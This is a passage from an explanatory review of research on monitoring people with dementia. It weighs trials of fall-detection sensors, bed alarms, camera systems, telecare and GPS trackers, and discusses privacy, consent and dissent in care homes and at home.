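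*Evaluation of Nobi Pilot, Lancashire and South Cumbria*, a newer and much larger study by Capstick, Akhtar and colleagues, had results in the same direction. It examined ceiling lamps that detect falls with optical sensors and alert staff. The lamps first ran in a "learning mode", recording falls without alerting staff. During this period, staff took an average of 11 minutes to reach a resident, compared with 2.99 minutes once the alerts were on. Because the lamps timed the response in both periods, better record-keeping can't explain the difference.

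The time a device saves depends on how long people waited without it. In an earlier pilot of eight lamps in one Lancashire home, the average response time reportedly fell from 57 minutes to under two. The baseline was 35 minutes in California and 11 in the larger Lancashire evaluation. A home where staff already come quickly has less to gain, while someone who lives alone may gain much more if somebody is available to respond.

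Sensors also don't help staff lift residents off the floor. In California, residents stayed on the floor for about seven minutes after the first staff member arrived, often because lifting them took two people. That time barely changed when the alerts began.

A quick response cannot undo an injury that happened on impact. Faster help should reduce dehydration and pressure sores, but Bayen and colleagues did not measure these complications. The benefit is a reasonable inference from the shorter waits, particularly for people who would otherwise have waited for hours.

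The daughter in the camera case can therefore argue that her mother will get help sooner, although a reliable sensor that records no images could achieve this too. Unlike such a sensor, a camera may also show why her mother fell, which could help prevent the next fall.

### Alarms that go off before a fall

The oldest way to prevent falls with a sensor is to warn staff when someone is getting up, which hospitals do with pressure pads on beds and chairs. The nurse then has to arrive before the patient falls, and an unsteady person can stand up and fall in well under a minute. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) cites an observational study in which 52% of alarms were false and nurses who were not already in the room took an average of 65 seconds to respond.

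Trials of these alarms have been disappointing since the first, a 70-patient trial in 1993. According to Pu and colleagues, none of the earlier trials found that alarms reduced falls, whether hospitals used them alone or with other measures. The largest trial to randomise individual patients was probably a British one with 1,839 patients, which linked bed and chair sensors to nurses' pagers. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2025) reports that injurious falls were 60% more common in the alarm group. This could easily have been chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from a 17% reduction to a threefold increase.

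Pu and colleagues instead tested what happened when hospitals cut back on alarms or stopped using them. Their trial covered 18 wards in Melbourne and 157,037 bed days (one bed day is one patient in a bed for one day) from April 2023 to January 2024. Every ward began with its usual alarms. The wards then switched, at different, randomly chosen times, to using few alarms or none.

A committee of managers and clinicians had decided in advance that the alarms would need to prevent two falls per 1,000 bed days, from a usual rate of roughly ten, to justify their cost, the staff time and the disturbance to patients. The researchers then checked whether they could rule out an increase that large when wards stopped using the alarms.

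For wards that reduced alarms, the trial narrowly ruled out an increase in falls larger than its allowed margin. The best estimate was 0.22 extra falls per 1,000 bed days, with an upper limit of 2.00, just below the margin. For wards that eliminated alarms, the best estimate was 0.90 extra falls and the upper limit was 3.68, so the trial did not establish whether eliminating alarms is safe. Fall rates did not differ significantly between either approach and usual practice, or between the two approaches.

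This doesn't show that alarms are useless. Most patients on these wards never had one, so a benefit to the few who did might barely have changed the ward's overall rate. Many wards also didn't follow the plan. Those assigned to eliminate alarms were alarm-free in only 29 of the 45 months researchers checked. The result would also offer little reassurance to a hospital that considered one extra fall per 1,000 bed days unacceptable.

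Still, the trial shifts the burden of proof to those who want to use alarms. Alarms have a definite drawback, since patients on wards that eliminated them reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less often, although they did not rate their sleep as better overall. More than thirty years of trials have not established that alarms prevent falls, so a care home that wants to put a bed alarm under a resident who dislikes it should have some other reason.

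### False alarms

A sensor that often gives false alarms can make people less safe, because staff become slower to respond or stop responding, a problem called alarm fatigue. Lee, Lee and Lee found that some systems gave less than one false alarm a day, while more than 40% of the alarms from certain pressure sensors were false. The proportion of real events detected ranged from 19% to 100% across systems.

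Even "less than one a day" can be a lot of false alarms, because falls are rare. People with dementia in nursing care fall about four times a year on average, according to figures that Bayen and colleagues cite. If a sensor gave just one false alarm a week for each person, staff would answer about thirteen false alarms for every real fall. Making the sensor less sensitive would reduce false alarms but miss more falls, so someone has to decide which matters more.

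Before it bought the lamps, the Lancashire health board installed cheaper radar sensors in 2023. They reported falls that had not happened and gave staff more work without enough benefit to justify it. Sawadogo and colleagues describe a 2021 survey in which only 12% of nursing home staff thought a camera system supported their work, and 76% would not buy it for a relative. They blame false fall alerts.

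Newer systems do better, at least in some hospitals. *Watching without walls* (Harerimana and Mchunu, 2026) reviews 25 studies of "electronic sitters", which are mostly cameras that let one person watch several patients from another room. One system with depth sensors detected more than 97% of target events. At first only 56% to 59% of its alerts were correct, but this later rose above 70%. It also warned staff a median of about 28 seconds before a patient got out of bed unattended. That is an improvement on a pad that goes off as the patient stands up, but it would still be too late for a nurse who takes 65 seconds to arrive.

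### A randomised trial of cameras

The best evidence that monitoring prevents falls comes from TELEHPAD, a trial that Sawadogo and colleagues ran in three French nursing homes from 2012 to 2017 and published in 2025. They randomly assigned 213 residents, whose average age was almost 88, to have a camera system in their bedrooms or not.

The cameras ran from 8 p.m. to 7 a.m. When the system detected a fall, it sent an alert to staff, who could see only a still image. If the cause of the fall was unclear, a committee could let a geriatrician watch the recording and then change the resident's care. So the system was supposed to prevent falls mainly by helping staff learn from earlier ones, and did not depend on a nurse reaching the bed within seconds.

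Over a year, 21 of the 104 residents with cameras had at least one serious fall, compared with 36 of the 109 without. If the cameras made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about three times in a hundred (p = 0.034).

Only 73 residents in the camera group and 91 in the control group completed the year. Most of the others died. Sawadogo and colleagues divided the number of fallers by everyone who had started, so a resident who died in the second month without falling counts as someone who avoided falls for a year. This makes the cameras look more effective than they were, because 31 residents left the camera group and only 18 left the control group.

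Dividing by the residents who completed the year gives a less impressive result:

| Residents with at least one fall | Cameras | No cameras | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious fall, out of all who started | 21 of 104 (20.2%) | 36 of 109 (33.0%) | 0.034 |
| Serious fall, out of those who completed | 21 of 73 (28.8%) | 36 of 91 (39.6%) | about 0.15 |
| Any fall, out of those who completed | 35 of 73 (47.9%) | 60 of 91 (65.9%) | about 0.02 |

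The difference in serious falls, which was the main reason for running the trial, could now easily be due to chance, but the difference in all falls probably isn't. This check is imperfect because it assumes that everyone who fell seriously completed the year, and comparing only the residents who stayed loses some of randomisation's protection against bias. A better analysis would count each resident's falls against the time that resident spent in the trial.

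The timing of the falls is also odd, because most of the difference between the groups arose while the cameras were off. Residents with cameras had 47 falls in the mornings and afternoons, compared with 90 in the control group. At night, when the cameras were on, they had 58 and the control group had 76. Dividing by the number who completed the year gives 0.64 daytime falls per resident with a camera and 0.99 per resident without, compared with 0.79 and 0.84 at night.

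This has innocent explanations. Better slippers or a change of medication would also help during the day, and the cameras may have picked up night-time falls that staff would otherwise have missed. But the staff who recorded the falls knew which residents had cameras, and Sawadogo and colleagues themselves suspect that staff who were sceptical of the system may have paid more attention to falls in the control group. That would produce such a gap even if the cameras prevented no falls.

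The definition of a serious fall also makes it harder to tell whether the cameras prevented falls. It included falls followed by dehydration, pressure sores or hypothermia, which often result from lying on the floor for a long time. Quicker help may therefore have made some falls less serious, which would be a benefit even if the cameras didn't prevent any falls.

TELEHPAD's results justify a bigger trial, but they are too weak for anyone to tell the woman's daughter that a camera will reduce her mother's falls.

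### Evidence from newer systems

TELEHPAD began in 2012, and computer vision has improved greatly since then. Newer systems still may not prevent more falls, because a system can detect falls almost perfectly but send its alert only after the person is on the floor.

*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined a camera system in a South Korean cancer ward. The system had detected 99.7% of falls in a set of test images. The study compared 3,002 hospital stays before the system was introduced with 3,002 similar stays afterwards. Patients fell 20 times before, with four falls causing injuries, and 17 times after, with six causing injuries. Neither the difference in falls nor the difference in falls causing injuries was statistically significant.

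The study recorded too few falls to rule out a large benefit or a large harm. After adjustment for patients' weight and risk of falling, its estimate was compatible with odds of a fall ranging from about a third lower to more than three times as high. The ward also rarely admitted patients with substantial cognitive impairment, so the study provides little evidence about dementia. But the result is what one would expect of a system that mostly sends alerts when a patient is squatting, bending over or already on the floor.

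Lee, Lee and Lee reviewed 20 studies of older fall detection systems in hospitals and care homes, and similarly found that the systems did not consistently reduce falls or injuries. One study of a dementia unit found a significant reduction of 1.6 falls a month, but it was not randomised. In some studies, recorded falls increased, perhaps because the sensors detected falls that staff would have missed.

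The results for electronic sitters look better. Of the 25 studies in Harerimana and Mchunu's review, 22 reported on falls, and the statistically significant reductions ranged from 25% to 79%. These systems might work better than a bed alarm because, in most of them, a person watches the patients and can speak to someone who starts to climb out of bed without going to the room first. It is less certain whether this would help patients with dementia, who might not understand where the voice was coming from.

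The quality of these studies is poor, though. Most compared a hospital before and after it installed the cameras, and only two of the 25 compared monitored patients with others in the same period. Several hospitals introduced other measures at the same time, such as hourly rounds or medication reviews, which could have reduced falls by themselves. Injurious falls dropped significantly in only four of the ten studies that reported them.

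### Why before-and-after results look better

The most impressive recent figures from English care homes also come from comparisons of this kind. Lancaster University's *Lancashire and South Cumbria Care home falls cut by a third* reports that falls dropped by 32% in 79 homes with Nobi lamps. Capstick and colleagues report 1.85 falls per resident per month while the lamps were in learning mode and 1.28 once the alerts were on. BCP Council (2026), which covers Bournemouth, Christchurch and Poole, announced that falls dropped by 49.2% in six homes that installed sensors that detect the sound of residents moving or calling out at night.

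Care homes that have had unusually many falls tend to have fewer afterwards even if nothing is done, an effect known as regression to the mean. Suppose that 100 identical care homes each average ten falls a month, with the number varying by chance. In any month, about 14 of the homes will have 14 falls or more, and those homes will average about 15. If a council then installs sensors in them, they will probably average ten falls the next month, a drop of about a third, even if the sensors have no effect.

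The Lancashire project chose homes with many ambulance call-outs over the previous year and put most of the lamps in the bedrooms of residents at high risk of falling. Regression to the mean probably explains only part of its result, because the lamps measured the baseline after the project had chosen the homes, when falls would already have dropped partway back to their usual rate. But a temporary rise in falls can last for months. A resident who falls repeatedly because of an infection or a new drug may still be falling when the lamp is installed, and then recover. Others who fall often may die or move away during the study.

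The ambulance figures are more open to doubt. Call-outs fell by 23% compared with homes that had no lamps, which helps to rule out changes that affected the whole region. But the homes with lamps were chosen because they had many call-outs, so even without lamps one would expect call-outs to drop more there than in homes that hadn't just had a bad year. The lamps may still explain some of the reduction, since staff could look at images of a fall to decide whether the resident needed to go to hospital.

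The effect also shrank as the project grew, which fits this explanation. In the first eight bedrooms, the lamps appeared to reduce falls by 84%. A modest real effect is quite possible, since the lamps counted falls in the same way before and after, and staff described moving furniture after seeing what someone had tripped over. However, the authors' own review of earlier research found that most fall detection devices did not reduce falls or injuries, but did reduce long waits on the floor, ambulance calls and hospital stays.

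Cornwall Council's *Sensor based falls prevention technology pilot* describes seven care homes that tried four kinds of sensor in 2024. Falls in those homes went down, but ambulance records going back to 2021 showed that falls had also been declining in the county's other care homes. Without that comparison, the drop would have looked like an effect of the sensors. The evaluators concluded that any direct effect was "at best modest".

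Ambulance trips in Cornwall dropped mainly because the ambulance service was dealing with more calls by telephone. Three homes with ceiling-mounted sensors had only one fall each and another had none, but numbers that small could easily be due to chance.

The Bournemouth pilot had no comparison homes, so nobody can tell how much of its 49.2% reduction would have happened anyway. Its organisers reported that two-thirds of the homes cut back their scheduled night checks. If residents slept better because nobody opened the door every two hours, they may have got up and fallen less often. That would be a good reason to use the sensors, but a home might get some of the same benefit by checking less often on residents who don't need it.

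### A trial that could settle it

A convincing trial would randomly assign whole care homes, because staff who learn something from one resident's recordings will probably use it to help other residents. It would also have to count falls the same way in every home. The simplest way to do this would be to install the same sensors in every home and leave the alerts off in half of them, as with the Lancashire lamps in learning mode. But the sensors in those homes would then record people lying on the floor without alerting staff, which is hard to defend now that there is fairly good evidence that alerts bring help sooner.

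A better experiment would give every home alerts after a fall. Half of the homes would also get the features that are supposed to prevent falls, such as warnings when someone starts to get up and regular reviews of recordings. No home would have to go without fall alerts for the experiment, and any difference in the number of falls would come from the preventive features.

The trial should also measure fractures and head injuries from hospital records, which depend less on what care staff notice or choose to write down. Sawadogo and colleagues cite estimates that nursing home residents fall 1.7 times a year on average and that about 4% of falls cause a fracture. At those rates, a trial would need far more residents than the 213 in TELEHPAD. It would have to follow about 6,500 for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-quarter reduction in fractures, and even more because residents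 of the same home tend to have similar risks.

A large Swedish study now being planned won't fill this gap. Its 2026 protocol, *Investigating the Implementation and Impact of AI-Assisted Fall Prevention in Hospitals*, describes ceiling sensors that track movement without recording video or sound and warn staff when a patient tries to get up. Researchers will observe how hospitals use the system rather than assign it at random. Staff will give some patients a sensor because they think those patients need one, so these patients will probably already be more likely to fall than others.

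## Whether monitoring at home keeps people independent

Many families and councils install monitoring hoping it will let someone with dementia stay in their own home longer. If it worked, it could justify some loss of privacy, since most people with dementia would rather live at home than in a care home. But independence also includes deciding how to live there. A woman whose son phones her whenever she opens the front door still lives at home but has less say over what she does there.

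Researchers have mostly measured whether people stay at home. Their trials test telecare, which links alarms and sensors in the home to a carer or a response service.

### Two large English trials

The Whole Systems Demonstrator recruited 2,600 people with social care needs in Cornwall, Kent and Newham in 2008 and 2009. Researchers randomly assigned whole general practices to either telecare or usual care. People in the telecare group received a base unit, a pendant alarm and an average of about four other devices, such as bed sensors or fall detectors. Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues (2013) found in *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services* that 3.1% of the telecare group moved permanently into a care home over the next year, compared with 3.2% of the usual care group.

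So few people in either group moved that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its result is compatible with anything from 43% lower odds of moving to 59% higher odds. The trial also did not specifically recruit people with dementia, although people with cognitive impairment could join if they had a carer nearby.

A later trial, ATTILA, did recruit people with dementia, and many more of its participants went into care. Howard, Gathercole and colleagues (2021) report its results in *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living*. The trial enrolled 495 people in 11 parts of England between 2013 and 2016. All had dementia or symptoms that suggested it. Their average age was about 81, and roughly half lived with a carer.

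A professional assessed which devices would help each participant. The 248 people in the telecare group were then supposed to get all of them, along with a response service. The 247 in the control group could have only smoke and carbon monoxide detectors and a pendant alarm. *The impact of assistive technology on burden and psychological well‐being*, which studied the participants' carers, also lists a key safe for the control group.

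During the trial, 200 of the 495 participants moved into care. The hazard ratio compares the rates at which the two groups moved, and a ratio below 1 favours telecare. The unadjusted ratio was 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.01), which looks like a 25% reduction that just missed statistical significance.

By chance, though, the telecare group started out slightly better at everyday activities such as washing and dressing. People who manage these well tend to go into care later, whatever devices they have. When Howard and colleagues adjusted for this difference, the ratio rose to 0.84, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.12. This figure may still make telecare look more effective than it is, because the adjustment didn't include scores on a test of memory and thinking. The telecare group also started out better on that test, averaging 18.7 out of 30 against 16.9.

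When the researchers planned the trial, they expected half of the control group to go into care within two years. At that rate, a hazard ratio of 0.84 would mean that about 44% of the telecare group did so, with a confidence interval from 35% to 54%. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a drop from 50% to 35%. The result makes a benefit that large unlikely, but a smaller one is still quite possible.

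### Why people moved into care

Howard and colleagues also compared the reasons for moving. Three of them differed noticeably between the groups:

| Reason for moving into care | Full telecare | Basic devices | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not manage everyday activities | 14 | 29 | 0.016 |
| Safety concerns | 12 | 4 | 0.043 |
| Wandering | 5 | 13 | 0.054 |

The first difference may partly reflect the telecare group's better start. The second is more surprising, since telecare is supposed to make people safer at home. Howard and colleagues suggest that the full package may have made people more aware of dangers and so shortened some participants' time at home. For example, a daughter who learns from a sensor that her father turns on the cooker at 3 a.m. may decide he can't live alone any more, even if he has been doing it for a year without coming to harm.

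The difference could also plausibly be due to chance. Only 16 people moved because of safety concerns, and when researchers compare several reasons for moving, one can easily differ this much by luck.

Another possibility is that telecare changed how people described the problem. Moves for wandering and moves for safety concerns add up to 17 in each group. A son who gets an alert whenever the door opens at night might call his father unsafe, while a son without alerts might say his father wanders. If so, the alerts changed the recorded reason for some moves but not the number of people who moved.

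These figures provide little evidence about people like the man in the tracker case, because assessors rated more than 70% of the participants as having a low risk of wandering and only 37 as having a high risk.

### Quality of life, as participants and carers rated it

Over two years in ATTILA, the telecare group had 0.105 fewer quality-adjusted life years than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.007 to 0.204), based on participants' own ratings of their health. This measure counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in poorer health as less, so the difference is equivalent to losing about 38 days of full health. When carers rated the participants' health, the groups did not differ significantly.

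Howard and colleagues advise caution, and there are good reasons to doubt that telecare caused this loss. Many participants' ratings were missing by the end, and the calculation didn't adjust for differences between the groups at the start. When the researchers compared how much each group's ratings had changed since the start, they found no significant difference.

Dementia alone is not a good reason to dismiss the participants' ratings. People with dementia may misjudge their own health, but that should affect both groups about equally. If missing data, chance and the groups' different starting points don't explain the result, telecare had an effect that participants felt but their carers didn't notice.

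For *Placing assistive technology and telecare in everyday practices of people with dementia* (2021), Lariviere, Poland and colleagues spent 208 hours at home with ten people in the telecare group of the ATTILA trial and their carers, observing them. Some carers replaced their usual care with devices, and some devices disrupted the everyday lives of the people they were meant to help.

The same paper describes an earlier study of oven timers, in which people with dementia rarely had any say in whether to install one. They then misunderstood the timer's alarms or the magnetic key that reset the oven. The person who used to cook might think the oven was broken, even if a carer reasonably thought the kitchen was safer.

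Anyone deciding about monitoring in a person's best interests will usually consult the carers. ATTILA is a reason to ask the person as well, even when a carer is sure the person is fine with being monitored. It doesn't prove, however, that carers overlook the harm monitoring does.

### What the trial tested

ATTILA tested the alarms and sensors that English councils were installing from 2013 to 2016, and councils often installed them badly. Professionals sometimes recommended devices that did not match the needs they had found, and people did not always receive what was recommended. Howard and colleagues call this a potentially major limitation, but they think it reflects how councils normally provided telecare.

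The two packages were also fairly similar. The full one cost an average of £322 per person over the whole trial, and the basic one cost £214. The smoke detectors and pendant alarms in the basic package may prevent a good deal of harm by themselves, so the trial measured the effect of adding devices, rather than the effect of telecare compared with none.

A modern system that suited its user might well do better, but newer trials have not yet shown that such systems keep people at home.

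### Newer systems

The closest successor to ATTILA is a Canadian trial that recruited from 2017 to 2020, which Donelle, Hiebert and colleagues (2025) describe in *Passive Remote Monitoring Technologies’ Influence on Home Care Clients’ Ability to Stay*. It included 313 older people receiving home care, each with a family member or friend as a carer. About a third of the older people had dementia. Researchers randomly chose 105 of them to receive a system that could include motion sensors, door sensors, pressure mats and cameras. The system alerted the carer, not a health professional.

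In Ontario, 10 of the 60 people with monitoring went into long-term care or were in hospital waiting for it within a year, compared with 27 of the 114 without. The hazard ratio was 0.7, but the confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 1.4. In Nova Scotia the ratio was 1.1, with an even wider interval. The trial had aimed to recruit 480 people, and its results are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm, although Donelle and colleagues see a promising trend in Ontario.

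Nova Scotians with monitoring also went to hospital more often than in the year before they joined. Like Howard and colleagues, Donelle and colleagues suggest that monitoring may have revealed a need for more care. They also offer an explanation they heard from provincial officials, that some families may use hospital admission to jump the queue for long-term care.

Lu, Silvera-Tawil and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Smarter Safer Homes Solution on Quality of Life*, randomly assigned 195 older people in Queensland, Australia, to receive monitoring software or go without it. The software spent 21 days learning how each person moved about, washed, dressed and prepared meals, and then flagged departures from that routine. If the change lasted two days, staff at the person's care provider would get in touch or alert the case manager.

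After six months, people with the system reported a slightly better quality of life on a questionnaire that covers safety, dignity and social contact. The difference was 0.045 on a scale from −0.17 to 1, about half the size the researchers had considered meaningful when they planned the trial. By twelve months it was smaller and no longer statistically significant, perhaps because of the pandemic. The system made no significant difference to how well people managed everyday activities.

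The analysis included only 130 of the 195 people. The trial also excluded anyone whose cognitive impairment was too severe for them to consent, so its results may apply to people who understand and accept monitoring, but not to the woman in the camera case.

In *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials*, Li, Allore and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from the Whole Systems Demonstrator to look for people whom telecare helped. They used machine learning to study 1,189 participants' ratings of their health. Telecare made no difference to these ratings on average, but some groups appeared to benefit more than others.

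The analysis is a poor guide to dementia because it grouped people who had died with those whose dementia left them unable to answer and those who had moved into long-term care. It then assumed that telecare never caused anyone to enter this group, which ruled out in advance the possibility that monitoring leads some people into care.

Companies now promise to predict problems. *Can Intelligent Monitoring Help Older Adults Live Safely at Home Longer?* (Congdon, 2026) describes a Canadian system called CHAH that combines optical sensors with a mattress pad. Its founder says that if someone's temperature rises and they use the bathroom more often, a nurse visits within an hour to test for a urinary infection. As of August 2026, only a small group of private customers had the system, and Congdon reports no trial results. One family decided against it because their mother had dementia and could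 not consent.

Researchers at the UK Dementia Research Institute are working on the narrower problem of keeping people safe at night. *Monitoring night‐time safety in households with dementia using ambient sensing technologies* (Serban, Horrocks and colleagues, 2025) describes software that monitors this using home sensors. Even if software detected every night-time outing, it might not help anyone live at home longer, because that also depends on who responds and what they decide to do.

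### Trackers

There is even less evidence for GPS trackers. A systematic review by Ehn (2021) found that services had piloted them successfully and users found them acceptable, but that there was insufficient evidence that they benefit older people's health and welfare. There still seems to be no randomised trial of whether trackers help people with dementia stay at home longer or walk alone more often.

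A working tracker can help a family find someone who is lost, and a trial might find that this prevents some moves into care. But the family in the tracker case can't cite research showing that wearing one will protect the man's independence, so they would have to check for themselves.

### Who uses the data, and for what

Trials that count moves into care don't show how monitoring changes life at home. Researchers from the University of Oxford and RAND Europe studied this in *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* (2025). They evaluated three English councils' use of motion, door, bed and fridge sensors, mainly for older people with dementia or frailty. They interviewed 51 staff and other professionals, 16 family carers and three people who lived with the sensors.

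Council staff used the data mostly to decide how much care someone needed. In one case, a care company asked for more hours, saying a client regularly stayed up until 2 a.m., but the sensors showed the client in bed at 11 p.m. In another, staff reduced help with meals because the data showed the person could prepare food if someone prompted them earlier in the day. Staff also used the data to argue for more funding and to check whether paid carers had done what they recorded.

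Some of these decisions probably made people more independent. The sensors also allowed one man to keep living alone even though his dementia was rapidly getting worse and he refused all home care. His daughter said he still had "his own little weird world".

Other decisions left people with less control. A son noticed on his app that his mother's front door had been open for three or four minutes. He rang her, and she said she had opened it to see who was passing. He told her not to do it again, although he thought she did it because she was lonely. Without the sensor, she would have kept looking out of her door, at a risk neither of them could measure.

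Families could lose influence too. One family thought that social workers had relied on sensor data to play down the danger of their grandmother's wandering, and found this very distressing. The grandmother had no real say in the monitoring either, because the family had told her the sensors were alarms for the property.

In nearly all of these cases, the data helped a professional or relative decide something about the person. In one exception, a man had been saying that he slept badly, and his mother took graphs of the sensor data from his nights to a specialist, who then investigated whether he had sleep apnoea. The data added weight to his own account, which is how supported decision-making would use it.

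Sensors also create work for families. One carer no longer had to make routine calls to check on the woman they looked after, and spent the time on medical appointments and transport instead. The son who had rung his mother about her front door said that seeing her move from room to room let him "breathe easy, until I look at the app again". In the council area with the most sensors, long-term monitoring depended entirely on relatives and friends, and staff worried about what would happen when a carer could no longer cope. Kadem and colleagues, who reviewed studies of sensors in dementia care from 2015 to 2025, conclude that such systems should support carers and not replace them.

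Some staff said that sensors saved money by delaying moves into care, but the evaluators could not get the data to test this. In one council, care packages for people with sensors cost about £1,005 a week at the start, compared with £725 for similar people without them. The evaluators think this gap probably reflects more complex needs that the council's records didn't capture. None of the three councils routinely recorded quality of life, so they could not tell whether the sensors had the effect that ATTILA's participants reported.

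One relative had gone further and added video cameras, and said the woman they were watching "would be mortified if she knew". The family had told her about the cameras, but the relative doubted she understood that anyone could look through them. This is close to the camera case, except that there was no written refusal to consider. The evaluators could not ask people like her for their views, because the governance rules for this kind of evaluation did not allow interviews with anyone who lacked the capacity to consent.

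## What people with dementia say about being watched

Researchers who ask people with dementia about monitoring mostly talk to those in the early stages, who can follow an interview. People with severe dementia seldom appear in these studies, and most of the evidence about what they want comes from how they behave when someone puts a device on their wrist or in their bedroom.

### Interviews in Germany

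*Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance* is based on interviews in 2021 and 2022 with 12 people with dementia, ten of them in the early stage, and 15 family carers. Most had never used the devices they were asked about, so the interviewers showed them short comic strips about a GPS bracelet, a camera that recognises emotions and a system that helps people get dressed.

The interviewers described two versions of the bracelet, one that sends the wearer's position to a carer all the time and one that sends a signal only when the wearer leaves a set area. Many interviewees, not only those with dementia, firmly rejected permanent tracking. Some said it would be patronising if people could no longer choose where to shop or whom to visit without others finding out. One man with dementia imagined someone who keeps going to a lake after his family has told him not to. With a tracker,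 he said, the family would always know and would reproach him afterwards.

He was realistic to worry about what his family would do with the information. The Englishwoman's son had used information from a door sensor in this way too, ringing to tell her off for opening her front door. A family could partly address the objection by choosing the version with a boundary and not storing any journeys, but that wouldn't help if the lake were outside the boundary.

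People with dementia also disagreed with each other. Some would accept less safety in return for more privacy or independence. Others did not want to go out alone more often, even with a bracelet, because they were afraid of accidents or getting lost. Many said they would not use any of the three devices now but could imagine doing so if their dementia got worse. The man in the tracker case was in much the same position when he agreed to wear one, and his later behaviour shows that such an answer may predict little about how a person will act later.

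Interviewees viewed GPS positively overall but were much more critical of the camera, which was meant to spot early signs of anger or distress and alert a carer without transmitting pictures or sound. Most still feared that it would invade people's privacy or suppress their emotions, so keeping the images inside the device, as many fall-detection cameras do, evidently wasn't enough to reassure them. But some of their objections were to carers calming people down whenever they got angry, so they might have been more willing to accept a camera that only detects falls.

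Twelve people are enough to show that opinions vary, but not how common each opinion is.

### A jury without dementia

A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who hear from experts, discuss a question at length and make recommendations. *Ethical perspectives on GPS tracking for people with dementia* describes one that met online in Germany in May and June 2022. It had 17 members aged 18 to 67, and none had dementia. The organisers chose them by lottery from people who had answered advertisements, balancing age, sex and education. The group was still better educated than the German population, and seven members worked or were training in medicine or care.

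The jurors met five times, for 16 hours in total, and heard from three experts. The organisers had asked one expert to favour GPS and another to criticise it. In their 15-page report, the jurors supported trackers on condition that their use was completely voluntary, and warned against indirect pressure, such as a care home refusing to admit people who won't wear one. They thought a court should be able to authorise tracking if someone could no longer consent and was a danger to themselves and others. They wanted providers to collect only the data needed to find a lost person, ideally without storing it.

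The jurors disagreed about how precise a tracker should be. Some wanted it to locate a person to within 100 metres, others to within 10 metres or as precisely as possible. A less precise location protects people who visit places their carers might disapprove of (the jurors' example was a brothel, which the report replaced with "stigmatized locations"). But someone searching a wood at night would have a hundred times as much ground to cover with a 100-metre radius as with a 10-metre one.

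They also disagreed about autonomy. The larger group thought trackers increase it by letting people move around safely on their own. The smaller group thought autonomy means doing as one pleases without outside control, and that surveillance cannot increase it. The researchers later interviewed 13 of the jurors and counted six supporters of GPS tracking, four people with reservations and three sceptics. The sceptics had become slightly more willing to accept trackers where the alternative was even more restrictive, but the two sides still disagreed after hours of discussion.

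The jury's views are better evidence of what people want before they develop dementia than of what they want after. One juror said she might not want other people to know where she was if she developed dementia. The report encouraged people to write down their wishes about tracking, but did not settle what should happen when those wishes conflict with what the person expresses later.

### Where carers see it differently

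In the German interviews, people with dementia generally rated privacy highly, while some carers were ready to restrict it for safety. *Ethical Tensions in the Use of Real-Time Location Systems in Dementia Care* (Liougas, Grigorovich and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies from other countries in which relatives who made decisions for care home residents put physical safety ahead of privacy. In some, relatives said they were willing to coerce or force a person with dementia to use a device.

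In 2023, Katigbak and colleagues interviewed 32 family carers in Houston, many of whom used cameras connected to their phones. One woman sometimes left her husband at their daughter's home and checked on him through a camera there. Most of the carers approved of remote monitoring, but one said that tracking people was "a denigrating violation of their integrity". The researchers did not interview the people being watched, including the husband.

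Professional carers are more divided than relatives. *Misalignments of values and preferences* (Tian, Wangmo and Savulescu, 2025) reports interviews with 23 of them in Switzerland and with 27 older people, most in their eighties or nineties. The researchers had not selected the older people for having dementia. A nursing home carer asked whether an injured resident should really have to wait three or four hours alone on the floor. A woman in her nineties who lived alone was less troubled by the idea and said that if she fell, she fell.

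Sometimes people with dementia wanted monitoring and professionals questioned it. One man who had been unable to get up after a fall wanted an alarm for times when his wife was out. Some professionals wondered what a very old resident would gain from monitoring, especially one who was ready to die.

Tian and colleagues recommend that carers and older people discuss what each wants from care and from old age before they choose a device. They also recommend a minimum standard of care that applies even if both would accept less. They did not interview carers together with the people they looked after, so their study doesn't show how often the two disagree. Still, a daughter who assumes her mother shares her priorities could well be wrong.

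### Assent and dissent

People who can't give legally valid consent can still show agreement (assent) or refusal (dissent) through words or behaviour. Researchers usually give dissent more power. A resident's assent does not replace her representative's permission, but her dissent can stop something her representative has permitted.

Staff can see that a resident objects and still not know how to respond. Before staff moved his tracker to his ankle, Robert Jenkins, the composite care home resident, had clasped his hands together so that nobody could put it back on his wrist. Staff had checked his skin and found no irritation. Their hour of training had not covered what to do if a resident refused, so they didn't know whether his refusal or his daughter's consent took priority. They could tell him only that the tracker was for his safety.

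Even that was only partly true, because the home had deactivated the band's call button and the system would not have found him if he had left the building. Liougas and colleagues conclude that the tracker gave him little or no immediate benefit.

Liougas and colleagues also warn that carers too often regard refusal as "resistiveness", a symptom of dementia, when it may be a valid choice. They want staff to look for the reason and try to deal with it. If the person still refuses, they say, staff should respect this, because a location system is not a necessary part of care. This argument is weaker when a tracker might protect someone from serious danger, as it might for the man in the tracker case.

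People can also refuse a device in ways that are riskier than the device itself. One Swiss carer told interviewers that residents who don't want a pressure mat beside the bed find acrobatic ways around it, such as climbing out over the foot of the bed. A frail person who does this is probably less safe than she would be without the mat, and staff who check only the alarm log will think she slept through the night.

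Residents' reactions are part of why some systems fail. For *Deploying location tracking systems in dementia care*, Grigorovich, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 47 people, including residents, about a location system that a care home had abandoned. They attribute its problems partly to ethical tensions and a poor fit between the technology and the way the home worked.

### SafelyYou's consent procedure

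The Californian study of SafelyYou, the camera system that shortened residents' time on the ground, shows how researchers can put these ideas into practice. The residents had severe cognitive impairment, so Bayen and colleagues needed consent from each resident's legal representative, usually a close relative. The procedure worked like this:

1. The researchers gave the representative spoken and written information and a consent form. Only the representative could say yes.
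2. They also explained the study to the resident. If she gave any sign, in words or otherwise, that she didn't want a camera in her bedroom, they left her out.
3. A resident who had joined could still withdraw at any time.
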